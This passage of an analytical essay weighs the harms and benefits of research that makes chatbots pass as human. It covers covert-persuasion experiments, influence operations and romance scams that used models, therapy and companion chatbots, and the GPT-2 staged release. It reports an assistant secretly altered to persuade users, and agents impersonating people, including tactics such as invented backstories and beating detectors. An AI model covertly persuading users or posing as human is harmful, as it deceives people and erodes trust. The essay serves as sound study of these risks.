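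Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations). The single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations), about ten times as much.

The assistant that was covertly trying to persuade users mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The rarity of these mentions doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even among people who did receive an argument from the assistant, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is a much weaker attempt at persuasion than a sustained argument.

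Users of the altered assistant were also somewhat more likely to call it biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it. A company that did this would risk losing customers for a very small political gain.

The participants knew that they were using a chatbot, so the experiment did not test impersonation. They also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. A machine posing as a person could enter a political forum and start an argument without being asked, and readers who took it for a fellow citizen wouldn't discount its opinions as the bias of a product. But it would lack the goodwill that an assistant earns by helping someone, and people can ignore strangers online. Measuring whether impersonation makes a machine more or less persuasive in real conditions would mean deceiving people without their consent, as University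 of Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

### Reach multiplied by effect

The two effects in the basic-income experiment are easier to compare as votes. Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by one. The number of votes that a campaign changes is roughly:

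votes changed = population × share reached × effect on those reached

Suppose a campaigner persuades 2 per cent of a population of one million to hold the open conversation. That would change 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.21 = 4,200 votes. A company that quietly altered an assistant used by the whole population would change 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 votes. The one-point figure already includes people who never saw the argument, so it needs no further reduction.

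On these figures, the company's weak effect on everyone adds up to more than the campaigner's strong effect on a few people. The campaigner would need to talk to nearly 48,000 people, almost 5 per cent of the population, to match the company's total effect.

But the 10,000 is much less certain than the 4,200. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the one-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true result could be anything from 16,000 votes lost to 37,000 gained, including zero. The finer opinion scale gives better, but still marginal, evidence that the stealth campaign had some effect. For the open conversation, the interval runs from 16.9 to 24.9 points, or about 3,400 to 5,000 votes.

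Even the estimate of 4,200 votes relies on a made-up reach of 2 per cent and assumes that the conversations take place close to polling day. If they took place several months earlier and the AI's effect faded as it did in the British experiments, where about 14 per cent of it remained, fewer than 600 of those votes would be left. The effect might also be smaller on an issue that voters care about more, since the researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it.

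Human canvassers would need about 4,700 hours, or nearly 600 eight-hour days, to hold 20,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. A language model removes almost all of that labour, but a political campaign would still have to find 20,000 people willing to argue with a stranger about economics, which is harder than finding the labour.

### What operators have been caught doing

Researchers found an early large example of social-media impersonation in 2023. Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* summarises work by Yang and Menczer, who traced more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and reply to one another. The accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. The owners probably wanted money, and they used the accounts mainly to make the websites look popular.

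Operators have become more ambitious since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations whose operators used the company's model, Claude. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, attempt to change what people believe or do. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two more. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that these two were the first campaigns OpenAI had rated as high-impact.

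Both companies rate influence operations from 1 to 6. On Anthropic's scale, a 1 means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher numbers mean it spread further.

| Operation | Main way of reaching people | Rating | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, working for various political sides | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 fake X accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
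| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 | Anthropic |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station | 4 | Anthropic |
| Iranian operation with invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen real news outlets | 4 | Johnson |
| Russian operation in Latin America | A front research centre, fake recordings and stories in the press | 5 | Johnson |

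The fake crowds were the least effective. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible reaction from real readers. The operations that reached more people used audiences that others had already built. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's cases, where stories planted in established media reached more people than fake social-media accounts did. Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had said earlier in an interview published by LAist that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but doesn't solve the problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

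An operation that tried to pass as ordinary people had a similar result. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write posts complaining about data centres in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Many real Americans already had the same complaints. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own activity.

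The Russian operation in Latin America is the most likely to have had a real effect, and conversation with machines played only a small part in it. Its front organisation, the Social Research Center, had an invented leader called Mia Clark and employed real people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently didn't know they worked for Russians, and that they wrote much of the centre's material themselves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it. Such a rumour could frighten a city's residents, but it didn't require a model that could hold a conversation.

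Official denials show that a story spread far enough to worry officials, but neither they nor the ratings, which measure spread, show how many people believed it. The Iranian operation received a 4 for getting its articles published, although many drew few comments or reactions. Operators' own figures are even less useful, because operators have superiors or clients to impress. The platform aimed at Malaysia had a setting for the number of artificial views for each target. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) concludes more generally that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

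These cases are also a poor sample. Companies can see only what happens on their own systems, so they miss operators who run open models on private machines, and they are least likely to catch the best-disguised campaigns. The reports could therefore understate the harm. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusually notable or novel, and it stopped some of them before they had built an audience. The reports are evidence that most of the campaigns companies have caught had little visible effect, but not that influence operations in general are harmless.

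One of Anthropic's cases suggests that audience size may be the wrong measure of harm. Operators copied a real activist's social-media account and used the copy to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran, while compiling profiles of other Iranians' arrests. Such an operation could reach only a few dozen people and still put some of them in prison. This one also relied directly on passing as human, specifically as the activist to people who knew him.

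### Swarms

A more alarming possibility is a campaign run by AI agents, which are programs that can take actions as well as write. *IO Factory* (2026) defines an AI swarm as a group of these agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared campaign goal. A swarm could run hundreds of invented people for months. They could chat about football and the weather, agree with one another at useful moments, and change their approach when an argument failed to persuade.

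Investigators have not yet reported a fully autonomous swarm working at scale. In the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described, people still chose the targets and the political line. In several of Anthropic's cases, Claude edited text for operations that people already ran. *IO Factory* simulated both the propagandists and the civilians, so its results can help researchers compare tactics but can't establish how real people would respond.

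There is probably no sharp line between a swarm and an ordinary campaign. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring several properties by degree, including how many agents there are, whether they keep lasting identities, how they coordinate and divide tasks, and whether they adapt to feedback. By that standard, the Malaysian platform was already partly a swarm, because its software ran about a thousand accounts and made each one behave normally for a while before using it. It apparently lacked a real audience, and more autonomy would not automatically provide one. A swarm that could make friends might do better, because people hear a friend's opinion without help from a newspaper or radio station. Experiments in which strangers talk for fifteen minutes provide little evidence about that danger.

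### Romance and investment fraud

Fraud can succeed by persuading far fewer people than a political campaign needs to. Ten changed votes make no difference to most campaigns, but a swindler who persuades ten people to send $5,000 each makes $50,000. In a romance scam, the swindler poses as a lover and eventually asks for money. In an investment scam, an apparent friend or adviser recommends an investment that doesn't exist. Many schemes combine the two. All of them require the victim to believe, often over weeks of messages, that they are writing to a sincere person.

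Criminals already use language models in scams that depend almost entirely on passing as human. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a scam run from Cambodia, in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. The operators prompted a model by hand to write some messages and left others to chatbots that kept the conversations going. Anthropic also reports a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users.

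When conversation becomes cheaper, scammers can profit from people who were not worth pursuing before. A scheme breaks even when the share of people who pay, multiplied by the average payment, equals the cost of a conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that the average victim loses $2,000 and that a hired worker's time costs $20 per target. The scheme then needs one target in 100 to pay. If a machine brings the cost down to 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. The scammer can then afford to pursue poorer or warier people, whom a human scammer would have abandoned after a day. Anthropic noticed the same effect in computer crime, where AI makes attacks cheaper but leaves the possible takings unchanged, so targets once too small to bother with become worthwhile.

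The charity experiment comes closest to fraud of the persuasion experiments because it measured how much money people gave. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus after a text conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Their conversation partners were either Claude or canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than those who had chatted about something non-political, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Again, nobody had told the participants whether their partner was human.

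The result is only a rough guide to real fraud. The charity was real and well known, and participants could lose at most a pound, which they had just been given. Someone asked to send savings to a lover they have never seen has much more reason to hesitate. The AI could also write at any speed and length, while a scammer posing as a lover would arouse suspicion by writing too quickly or too much. On the other hand, a real swindler can lie without limit and has weeks to win a victim's trust.

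Two limits on political persuasion hardly apply to fraud. One is that the effect can fade. When the researchers gave participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation on donations. Fading matters little to a fraudster, who already has the victim's money by then. The other is reach. A fraudster doesn't need to interest a whole population in economic policy, only to find a few people who are lonely or short of money and willing to reply.

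The harm that the technology adds is smaller than the total harm of fraud, because people ran romance scams by post long before chatbots existed. A gang that replaces fifty workers with a model and cheats the same people saves on wages but doesn't increase the victims' losses. Losses rise if the gang uses the savings to contact more people, or if the model succeeds where its workers would have failed. Annual totals for romance fraud don't show which of these is happening. Finding out would require comparing similar schemes with and without automated conversation. The gang would also still need accounts that platforms don't close and ways to collect the money, which the model's text doesn't provide.

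Even so, the case for premise 2 is stronger for fraud than for politics. Losing a pension to an invented fiancée is a serious harm, and criminals are already using models to write to potential victims. Even a rough idea of the criminals' motive and costs is enough reason to expect more of this fraud. In politics, producing messages has repeatedly proved easier than changing minds with them.

### The cost of suspicion

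Machines that pass as human might also do harm by making people doubt one another. Someone who has read about fake accounts may dismiss a real neighbour's complaint as the work of a bot. A politician caught on a genuine recording can say a machine made it. The Bolivian government's denial about the water supply was true, but citizens who come to expect both fake leaks and official denials will find it harder to tell which statements are true.

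Suspicion of machines can lead readers to dismiss real people. The students who read Turing-test transcripts for Rathi and colleagues doubted real people more often than they doubted the best version of GPT-4. If a reader made mistakes at the same rates on an online forum with 950 messages from people and 50 from machines, they would dismiss 399 of the genuine messages (42 per cent) and catch 11 of the artificial ones (22 per cent).

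Real readers are probably less suspicious than students who were asked to look for machines. Most people don't wonder whether a message about a lost cat came from a program. The example shows that suspicion can do more damage than the machines it is meant to catch, but not how common such suspicion is.

The distrust caused by misuse would be difficult to measure. Surveys can ask whether people trust the news or strangers online, but scandals, wars and political quarrels also affect the answers, and there is no comparable country without chatbots to use as a control group. People's answers may also differ from what they do when a stranger asks for help. Researchers could show some volunteers examples of fake accounts and then see whether they reject genuine messages more often, but that would measure the effect of the warning. Part of the distrust may come from news coverage of misuse, including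 campaigns that hardly anyone saw.

Velez and colleagues measured trust after exposure to a manipulative assistant, but only trust in that assistant. After eight weeks, users of the altered assistant said they trusted it about as much as other users trusted theirs, but they were more likely to call it biased and less inclined to keep using it. If people can notice manipulation without reporting any loss of trust, the usual survey question about trust may not detect some of the harm.

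Some distrust is also useful. People who have learned to be suspicious when a stranger professes love and offers investment tips are harder to defraud. Distrust does harm when it falls on honest people, and a single trust score can't distinguish that from ordinary prudence. A better measure would record, in the places where people normally read messages, how often they reject genuine ones and how often they accept false ones.

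## What the research is good for

Premise 3 is that the benefits of the research do not outweigh the harm. Many of the benefits do not depend on anyone mistaking a model for a person. To see which ones do, imagine a model that kept all its knowledge and conversational skill but that nobody could mistake for a human. Any benefit this model could still provide is a reason to improve models' conversational skill, but not to make models that pass as human.

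Some benefits of this research don't depend on a model passing as human, because they need only clear and relevant language. Others need a human manner, such as warmth or hesitation, but still work when users know they are talking to a machine. A few need the user not to know. Conversational skill is so hard to separate from the ability to pass that a restriction on improving conversation would lose all three kinds of benefit, including the first two, which need no concealment.

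### Benefits that need only fluency

The best-tested example is talking people out of conspiracy theories. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises the original study, in which 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers reviewed a sample of the chatbot's arguments and found 99 per cent of them true.

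Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two more experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why this works (*Just the Facts*, 2026). Participants described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued against it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
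|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Other changes may have made a moderate difference, because the comparisons were small and each could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect. Even so, the conversations worked on people who knew that they were talking to a machine and what it was trying to do.

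Costello and colleagues estimate that a single message written for the participant had 79 per cent of the effect of a dialogue. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after the single message, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated.

These experiments also give a rough idea of how much a better model adds. The standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment, which used GPT-4, and by 14.6 points in the second, which used the much later GPT-5.2. The participants and some of the procedures also differed, so the newer model may not account for the whole difference. Even if it does, a model from 2023 already provided most of the benefit, and further research can account only for the rest.

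Making the model seem human did not help either, at least in an experiment with 955 people that Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and gave the model either a neutral or a human-like style. Neither change made a detectable difference. Of the participants who were told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human.

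Models can also use this skill to argue people into conspiracy theories. But this evidence suggests that a debunking service could put "AI" at the top of every page and still be almost as effective.

Tutoring, like debunking, mostly doesn't require a model to pass as human. An article from the University of Sydney suggests that models could fit explanations to a reader's level and act as Socratic tutors, which teach by asking questions. If a pupil can't see why dividing by a half makes a number bigger, a question that exposes the mistake helps just as much when the pupil knows a machine asked it. Some pupils might work harder for a teacher whose good opinion they value, but a machine could motivate them that way only by pretending to have opinions of them.

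Help with writing is harder to classify because the user and the reader are different people. Someone with dyslexia, or with aphasia after a stroke, can give a model a few words and get back a finished letter to a landlord, who may not know that a machine wrote it. If the landlord could tell, the letter would still describe the leaking roof, but it would also reveal that the tenant had needed help, and the landlord might take it less seriously. This benefit therefore depends partly on the text passing as human. The letter is much less deceptive than a fake supporter, because the tenant is real and means what the letter says. The same is true when someone who cannot speak uses a model to expand a few typed words into a spoken sentence.

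### Benefits that need a human manner

Therapy is the benefit most likely to depend on a chatbot seeming human. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers trained on therapeutic practice. The researchers gave it to 106 Americans with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and compared them with 104 people with the same conditions who had no access to it. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19 per cent among those at risk of eating disorders.

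Those percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. The control group received nothing in Therabot's place, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from having something to turn to. Users knew Therabot was software but still reported a bond with it similar to the one patients report with human therapists. Jacobson, the study's senior author, thought people felt comfortable partly because a bot "won't judge them", which would mean that telling users they are talking to a bot sometimes helps.

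In a larger trial in Israel, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed students to twelve weeks of an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 more than the waiting list. These differences are almost equal, so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting, and the AI platform's advantage over it is weak evidence that a machine can replace a good therapist. The AI group's depression also improved by 1.99 points more than the waiting list's, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. According to EurekAlert!, the platform alerted a human support team, available day and night, when it detected acute distress.

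Other results are less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 400 pregnant people and new parents from American ethnic minorities. Half got access to a maternal health chatbot and half got monthly children's books. A year later, the groups' anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points and their depression scores by 0.23, both well within what chance could produce. Participants did not have to be distressed to join, so they had less room to improve than those in the other trials.

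Reviews that pool many trials find a small benefit from therapy chatbots at best. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), Yesil summarises a review of 20 randomised trials, which found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, this means about 58 per cent of chatbot users end up better off than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 per cent if chatbots had no effect. Under a more cautious calculation, the effect on depression could be zero. The effect on anxiety was not statistically significant, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

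An earlier review of 14 trials, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025), found a slightly larger average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. It also calculated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.85 and 1.67. A health service that adopted one of these chatbots could therefore expect anything from serious harm to an enormous benefit, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular product.

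Zhang found that chatbots designed mainly for company or emotional support worked better than those designed for specific tasks. This is some evidence that a human manner contributes to the benefit, though it comes from only 14 trials, and the two kinds of chatbot may have differed in other ways. But the review that Yesil summarises found that generative chatbots showed more empathy than scripted ones without building a stronger bond with users than other conversational programs did. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment in a small trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, and found no significant differences in depression or anxiety between the three.

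A chatbot can also seem warm without being a skilled therapist. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that researchers scored a chatbot on a scale for human therapists and found it remarkably empathetic but inconsistent at adapting techniques to the person it was treating. Developers who want to help patients would do better to work on that weakness than on making the program sound more human.

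The case for human-likeness is stronger in practice conversations for clinicians. A medical student learning to ask about alcohol needs a patient who hesitates, changes the subject and understates the number of drinks, because a tidy summary of symptoms would teach the student very little. The student knows that the patient is invented, just as students know when a medical school hires an actor. Hasan and colleagues had this use in mind but did not test whether their models made anyone a better interviewer.

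This exercise works just as well with a label on the screen saying that the patient is an AI. But once researchers have built a convincing practice patient, someone else can remove the label and use the model to pose as a lonely widow on a dating site.

### Benefits that need the user not to know

The best evidence that concealment can help comes from another experiment on conspiracy theories. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had 554 British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine hold text conversations. Some discussed a theory about the disease with a model introduced as an AI. Others did so with the same model but believed they were talking to a trainee social worker, a journalist or a communication student. Belief fell by about 7 points among those who knew about the AI and 13 points among those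 who did not.

The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots and are especially wary of them when the subject is health, which would explain why Boissin and colleagues found no such gap a year earlier.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human but had no reason to exclude anyone comparable from the group that knew about the AI. Those who remained in the concealed group may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the average fall in that group would have been about 8.7 points, close to the 7 points in the disclosed group. They probably did change their minds somewhat, but less than those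 who stayed.

The writing style may also have hurt the disclosed AI's results. To keep the messages comparable, the researchers had the model write in a human-like and less polite style in both groups, and people who expected an AI may have found this odd. A chatbot that wrote in its usual style might have lost less by disclosing that it was an AI.

Concealment has a more straightforward use against criminals. A bank could have a model pose as a gullible customer to waste a fraudster's time. This would work only until the fraudster realised the customer was a machine, and few people would think the deception wronged the fraudster. But existing models can probably already do this, since they only have to convince someone who is hoping to find a victim.

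### Knowledge and defence

Researchers also use these models to study manipulation, which often doesn't require concealment. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The experiment measured how persuasive a dishonest model can be. Afterwards, the researchers told participants where the model had deceived them and used a second conversation to correct its false claims.

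Ballot and colleagues could not have measured the effect of believing that a partner is human without creating that belief. They recruited only people who had agreed to take part in deceptive studies, instructed the model to admit to being an AI if anyone asked, explained the deception at the end and let participants withdraw their data. These precautions make the research much less ethically objectionable than it would have been if the researchers had posted on a public forum.

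Developers need convincing fakes to train detectors, which are programs that try to tell machine-written text from human text. A detector trained only on the polished prose of ordinary assistants will miss text from a model that uses slang and makes typing mistakes. However, developers can produce suitable fakes with existing models and prompts, and a propagandist can exploit a published detector by generating twenty versions of a post and publishing the one it rates most human.

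Experiments on passing as human also serve as a warning to the public. People who know how often judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human have good reason not to trust their own ability to spot a machine. The University of Sydney article proposes a standard test of human-likeness, with a rating that companies would have to disclose. Such a test would require researchers to study how well models pass as human, but not to make them better at it.

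The need to defend against a threat can't justify creating it. Since this threat already exists, measuring it is worthwhile, but each further demonstration that people can't recognise a chatbot adds less than the last. Tests in a new language, or with a group that fraudsters target, such as older people, would add more than another test with American students.

### Dependence

Some users who know they are talking to a machine still come to rely on it emotionally, as Weizenbaum's secretary may have begun to do. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who turned to AI companions for reassurance more and more often, and became distressed when a companion's behaviour changed. One wrote that venting to an AI felt sad "because it feels like I have no one else".

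A companion chatbot can relieve a person's loneliness and also make them dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but showed more signs of problematic use. It also describes users of Replika, a companion app, who felt intense loss after the company altered the chatbot they were attached to. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), experiments have found that companions can relieve loneliness temporarily, but a study of longer use found that people could become more isolated offline.

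The best controlled evidence is more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But three weeks is a short time for friendships to weaken, and people who use a companion because a researcher asked them to may differ from those who seek one out. A trial of this size could also easily miss a serious effect on one user in a hundred.

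A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a service that offers invented characters to talk to, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted less human contact and, through that, lower well-being. The study corrected statistically for the 63 per cent who did not return, but it did not assign people to the service at random. Someone whose marriage is failing, for example, may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more without the chatbot causing any of it.

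Experiments with simulated users are even weaker evidence. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a simulation in which 34.4 per cent of conversations between popular character chatbots and simulated vulnerable users made the users' symptoms worse. A developer can use such conversations to find replies to fix, but the figure does not mean that a third of real users deteriorate.

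Dependence is a cost of the research, but it isn't misuse. The user wants company, the company provides the product it advertised, and nobody need intend any deception or harm. A firm that deliberately made its companion plead with users not to log off would come much closer to manipulation. Where nobody intends harm, dependence belongs on the benefit side of premise 3, as a deduction. If B is the benefit that the research adds, C is the cost to people who use the models as intended, and M is the added harm from misuse, then the benefits outweigh the harm only if

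B − C > M

Companion apps could therefore weaken the case for the research even if there were no fraud. Telling the apps' users that they are talking to a machine would not reduce C much, because they already know.

### Whether human-like conversation is worth having

Some people benefit simply from talking to a chatbot that sounds human. Someone awake at three in the morning with a sick parent may enjoy talking to an invented friend who remembers the parent's name, and may feel better for it even if no clinical scale records a change. Readers grieve for characters in novels, and nobody treats that grief as a mistake. On this view, adults who understand what they are talking to can judge for themselves whether the conversation is worthwhile, and a developer who made every chatbot sound mechanical would deprive them of a benefit.

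People who want models to sound less human reply that a novel doesn't respond to its readers or try to keep them talking. A warm reply invites users to trust and confide in a program that has done nothing to deserve it, and most tasks don't need warmth. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human, readers liked its answers about as much as before. Some users find the warmth irritating. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot*, one participant said that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", though another found a message kind despite knowing that a program had written it.

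How human an assistant should sound depends largely on whether people value sympathetic words or the fact that someone cares. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that many people prefer a human's sympathy even though they rate the machine's more highly. They seem to want something besides good wording, and a chatbot can supply it only by misleading them. This supports a plain manner for assistants that answer tax questions, since people don't use them for company, but it doesn't support removing the human manner from practice patients or from companions that adults have knowingly chosen.

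### A support line in three versions

Suppose a charity runs a text line for lonely and anxious people, has too few volunteers at night, and uses a language model to answer some of the messages.

In the disclosed version, the first message tells people that they are writing to an AI and offers a place in the queue for a volunteer. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes the most relevant research. People felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, but the AI's replies were good enough to make up for it, so people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the researchers labelled the replies accurately. The disclosed line could therefore offer about as much comfort per message as the volunteers do, at least in brief exchanges. It would lose people who want a human and won't wait, but the charity could reduce that loss by rostering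 more volunteers at the busiest hours.

In one version, the model signs itself "Sam" and admits to being an AI only if someone asks. This protects people who are already suspicious, but the safeguard weakens as the model seems more human, because fewer people will think to ask. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, about two-thirds of the people who were told that their partner was human apparently never doubted it. Invented backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes helped make the deception convincing.

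In the hidden version, Sam denies being a machine. The charity keeps the callers who would have refused to talk to an AI, and the others may feel more understood than they would have with either a disclosed AI or a volunteer. But that extra comfort comes from a false belief, which would be an objection even if every caller felt better. If callers found out, they might stop trusting the volunteers as well. And a caller who tells Sam at three in the morning that they have taken an overdose may not call anyone else, because they believe a person already knows.

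## Whether withholding research prevents misuse

Even if the research does more harm than good, restricting it would achieve little unless premise 4 is true, that the restriction would prevent much of that harm. The closest thing to a test was in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months.

### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure this was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the consequences.

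In May, OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing the larger versions one at a time and letting selected partners study the rest.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | Average credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Not tested |
| May | 355 million weights | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million weights | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | 6.91 |

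The scores come from a survey by two outside researchers, Kreps and McCain, included in OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI had each version write 300 continuations of the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested in their written comments that the story had no human author. The researchers had asked for comments on credibility, not authorship, so this is only weak evidence that the stories passed as human.

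In the October survey, the difference between the two largest versions was too small to distinguish from chance, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the largest. The difference between the versions with 355 million and 774 million weights was clearer, but the 774-million version had already been public for two months, so the survey could inform only the final release. In an earlier survey, which used stories a person had picked from the model's output, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, and it released the 774-million version in the same post.

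OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found no working tools, only some people discussing misuse, most of whom had little technical understanding. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that the model could be misused when they fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, would be much harder to observe.

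### The people who copied it

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size version. Two student attempts turned out very differently.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his own 1.5-billion-weight model on 1 July. He had worked on it for about 200 hours and spent 600 to 800 euros, and Google had given him free computing time. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion that quotes his posts at length, he asked for objections and talked to OpenAI's staff and to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He still believed most of his original arguments, but he decided against publishing because he thought someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and researchers needed to get used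 to respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

Leahy's model also turned out to be poor. In *Addendum*, a postscript to his explanation, he reported that on one standard test its predictions of each next word were about as uncertain as a choice among 44 equally likely options. The figure for OpenAI's model was 19. Leahy had used at least as much computing hardware as OpenAI but lacked some details of its method, so withholding them had slowed down at least one capable person.

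Later in August, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling published a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that its results were similar to OpenAI's on most test datasets, and estimated that the computing, which Google again provided, was worth about $50,000. They had adapted the code of Grover, a model that researchers in Seattle built to write and detect fake news. The Grover team had followed OpenAI's example and withheld the weights of its largest model, but the students needed only the code, which the team had published.

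The Brown graduate students also had to rebuild the training data, because OpenAI had kept it private, and they published their version as OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) put its downloads at nearly 500,000 a month.

### Praise, suspicion and hindsight

Some researchers dismissed the decision to withhold the model as a publicity stunt. Others suggested that the company rename itself "ClosedAI" (Crootof, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). A laboratory that calls a model too dangerous to release will get attention whatever its motives, so the headlines are weak evidence of what those motives were. The motives also have no bearing on whether withholding the model prevented misuse.

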